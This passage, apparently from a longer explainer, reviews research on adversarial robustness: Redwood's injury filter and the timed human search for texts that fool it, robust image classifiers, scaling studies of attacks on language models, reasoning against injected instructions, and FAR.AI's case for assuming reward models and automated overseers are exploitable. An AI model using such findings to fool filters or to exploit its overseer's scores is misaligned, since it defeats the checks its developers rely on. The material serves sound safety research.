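Even if a filter misses none of n injurious texts, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, because a filter with that miss rate would still catch all n about 5% of the time, or (1 − 3/n)ⁿ. To show that a filter misses fewer than one in 100,000, a developer would need it to catch all of about 300,000 injurious texts. In Redwood's test, 2.4% of the texts were injurious, so at that rate people would have to label about 12 million texts.

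The interval also applies only to texts from the same stories and the same language model. It doesn't bound the miss rate on texts written to fool the filter, which the contractors showed they could produce in less than an hour.

### Why the search could tell the filters apart

The ordinary test couldn't show whether adversarial training had helped, because a difference between two and three misses can easily be chance. If the training had halved the true miss rate from 0.08% to 0.04%, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a test would need about 59,000 injurious texts, 24 times as many as Redwood had.

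Searching for failures finds them much faster than the ordinary test, which turned up about one miss per 50,000 labelled texts. A contractor with the rewriting tool found one every 13 minutes, so Ziegler and colleagues could compare the filters by how long a search took. The table gives the average time to find a new failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | First filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
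| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time in both cases, and the intervals for the two filters don't overlap. Most texts that fooled the final filter also fooled the earlier ones, so its remaining failures were largely old ones that training hadn't removed.

These results are consistent with the ordinary test. Search time measures how easily people can find failures, while the miss rate measures how often failures occur when no one is looking for them, so the training could increase search time without noticeably changing the miss rate.

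Redwood had hoped to build a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. The team later judged that it had fallen well short and that its first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a text with an explicit, fatal injury. The filter gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

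The team also found that the filter had barely learned from the failures. At a threshold of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held out from training, although most of them were injurious. The researchers suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the filter detecting surface cues that marked a text as the contractors' work. They thought a larger model, more frequent retraining and more attention to blatant failures might have worked better, so they didn't treat the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work.

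### Robust accuracy of image classifiers

Images provide the longest record of what adversarial training can achieve, because researchers have measured progress against the same sets of changes for years. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' classifier to 71% six years later on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024.

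*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust classifier for each image collection. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each one by up to 8/255 for the two CIFAR collections and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Images | Robust accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier on unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier on unaltered images |
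|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Part of the gap on unaltered images exists because the best ordinary classifiers use better designs. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet classifiers with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust ones were still 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. This fits the single-pixel example, where robustness means giving up a fragile but very informative pattern.

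The leaderboard is incomplete, and its newest classifier dates from 2024. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 classifier with a robust accuracy of 71% on ImageNet, well above that of the best classifier listed. It had about a billion parameters and was trained on about five billion examples.

More computation alone probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict robustness from model size, data and computation. The formulas predict that CIFAR-10 robustness will level off near 90%, which is about their estimate of human accuracy on the same attacked images. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best classifier used a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong, but the researchers conclude that further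 progress needs better methods and a better definition of S, as well as more computation.

### Larger language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The attacks searched for a few tokens that would make the classifier fail when added to its input. Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest model almost every time but fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

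Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same robustness.

The benefit of adversarial training depended on how closely the test attack resembled the training attack. The researchers trained the models on attacks that added tokens to the end of a text. When the test attack inserted tokens 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. Guards trained to give consistent verdicts on paraphrases had a similar problem with new styles of writing.

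Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. At any fixed model size, when a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more computation to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. If the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, a defender who used a hundred times as much would make the attacker use only ten times as much. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if that trend continues, attacking may eventually take more computation than defending. It is unclear whether the trend has continued, because the largest models in these experiments were small compared with the leading models of 2026.

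### More computation when the model answers

A developer can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training on the attacks. As the models reasoned for longer, the attack's success rate fell towards zero in many tasks with clear rules, such as doing arithmetic while ignoring instructions inserted into the text.

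Longer reasoning didn't reliably help models resist requests for harmful information. Attackers could often word requests so that it was unclear whether answering would break the policy, and even human judges disagreed about such cases. Reasoning may help a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar input, but it can't determine where the boundary lies when the rule doesn't define one.

More reasoning also did little against altered images. In the OpenAI tests, adversarial images fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time with the most reasoning shown. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reasoning helps mainly if training has already made the model somewhat robust, because a model has to perceive an altered input correctly before it can reason about it. The researchers added a warning about the attack to the instructions of three image-reading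 models and measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the attack is further from succeeding. In the model with the most adversarial training, the warning raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1. The attack still succeeded against the model with no adversarial training. The researchers ran each condition only twice, but they also found that longer reasoning helped another model much more after they made its image-processing part robust.

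More reasoning can even make a model less robust. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happens consistently when attackers can see the intermediate steps, which OpenAI's experiments assumed were hidden. All of these results come from models that newer ones have since replaced.

### Improve the filter or assume that it will fail?

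Some researchers expect that models will become robust with enough effort. They can point to the rise on CIFAR-10, the doubled search times in Redwood's experiment, and Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models favour the defender. Ordinary software is a precedent, since most operating systems probably still have serious flaws but few attackers can find them.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose staff also did much of the scaling study by Howe and colleagues, argued for a different approach in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for aligning an AI system use a helper model to train or check it, such as a reward model or an automated overseer. FAR.AI recommends assuming that the helper is exploitable and designing alignment methods that still work if it is.

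The argument relies partly on the slow progress on images and partly on Go, where even superhuman programs have weaknesses. Researchers at FAR.AI trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Go programs are built to withstand opponents, so one might expect them to be harder to exploit than filters. Published defences often weaken under attacks adapted to them, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that over 50 have been broken this way.

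In March 2023, FAR.AI subjectively estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly), a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures remained. FAR.AI also acknowledged contrary evidence, including that more capable models are often more robust and that many current weaknesses may simply reflect incompetence.

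How much robustness a filter needs depends on how long attackers can search for failures. Suppose the time needed to find a failure is exponentially distributed and an attacker gives up after an hour. If the average time is 13 minutes, the attacker succeeds 99% of the time. Doubling the average to 26 minutes, as Redwood did, lowers the success rate only to 90%. Raising the average to 260 minutes, twenty times the original, would lower the success rate to 21%. That would be a substantial gain for a filter that faces people with limited patience or a limited number of attempts.

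A training process that uses the filter as its reward doesn't stop searching for failures after an hour, so even a twentyfold improvement might only delay the failure. FAR.AI accordingly rates the risk of exploitation as high when a system trains on a helper model's scores, and as low to medium when developers use the helper only to check the finished system.
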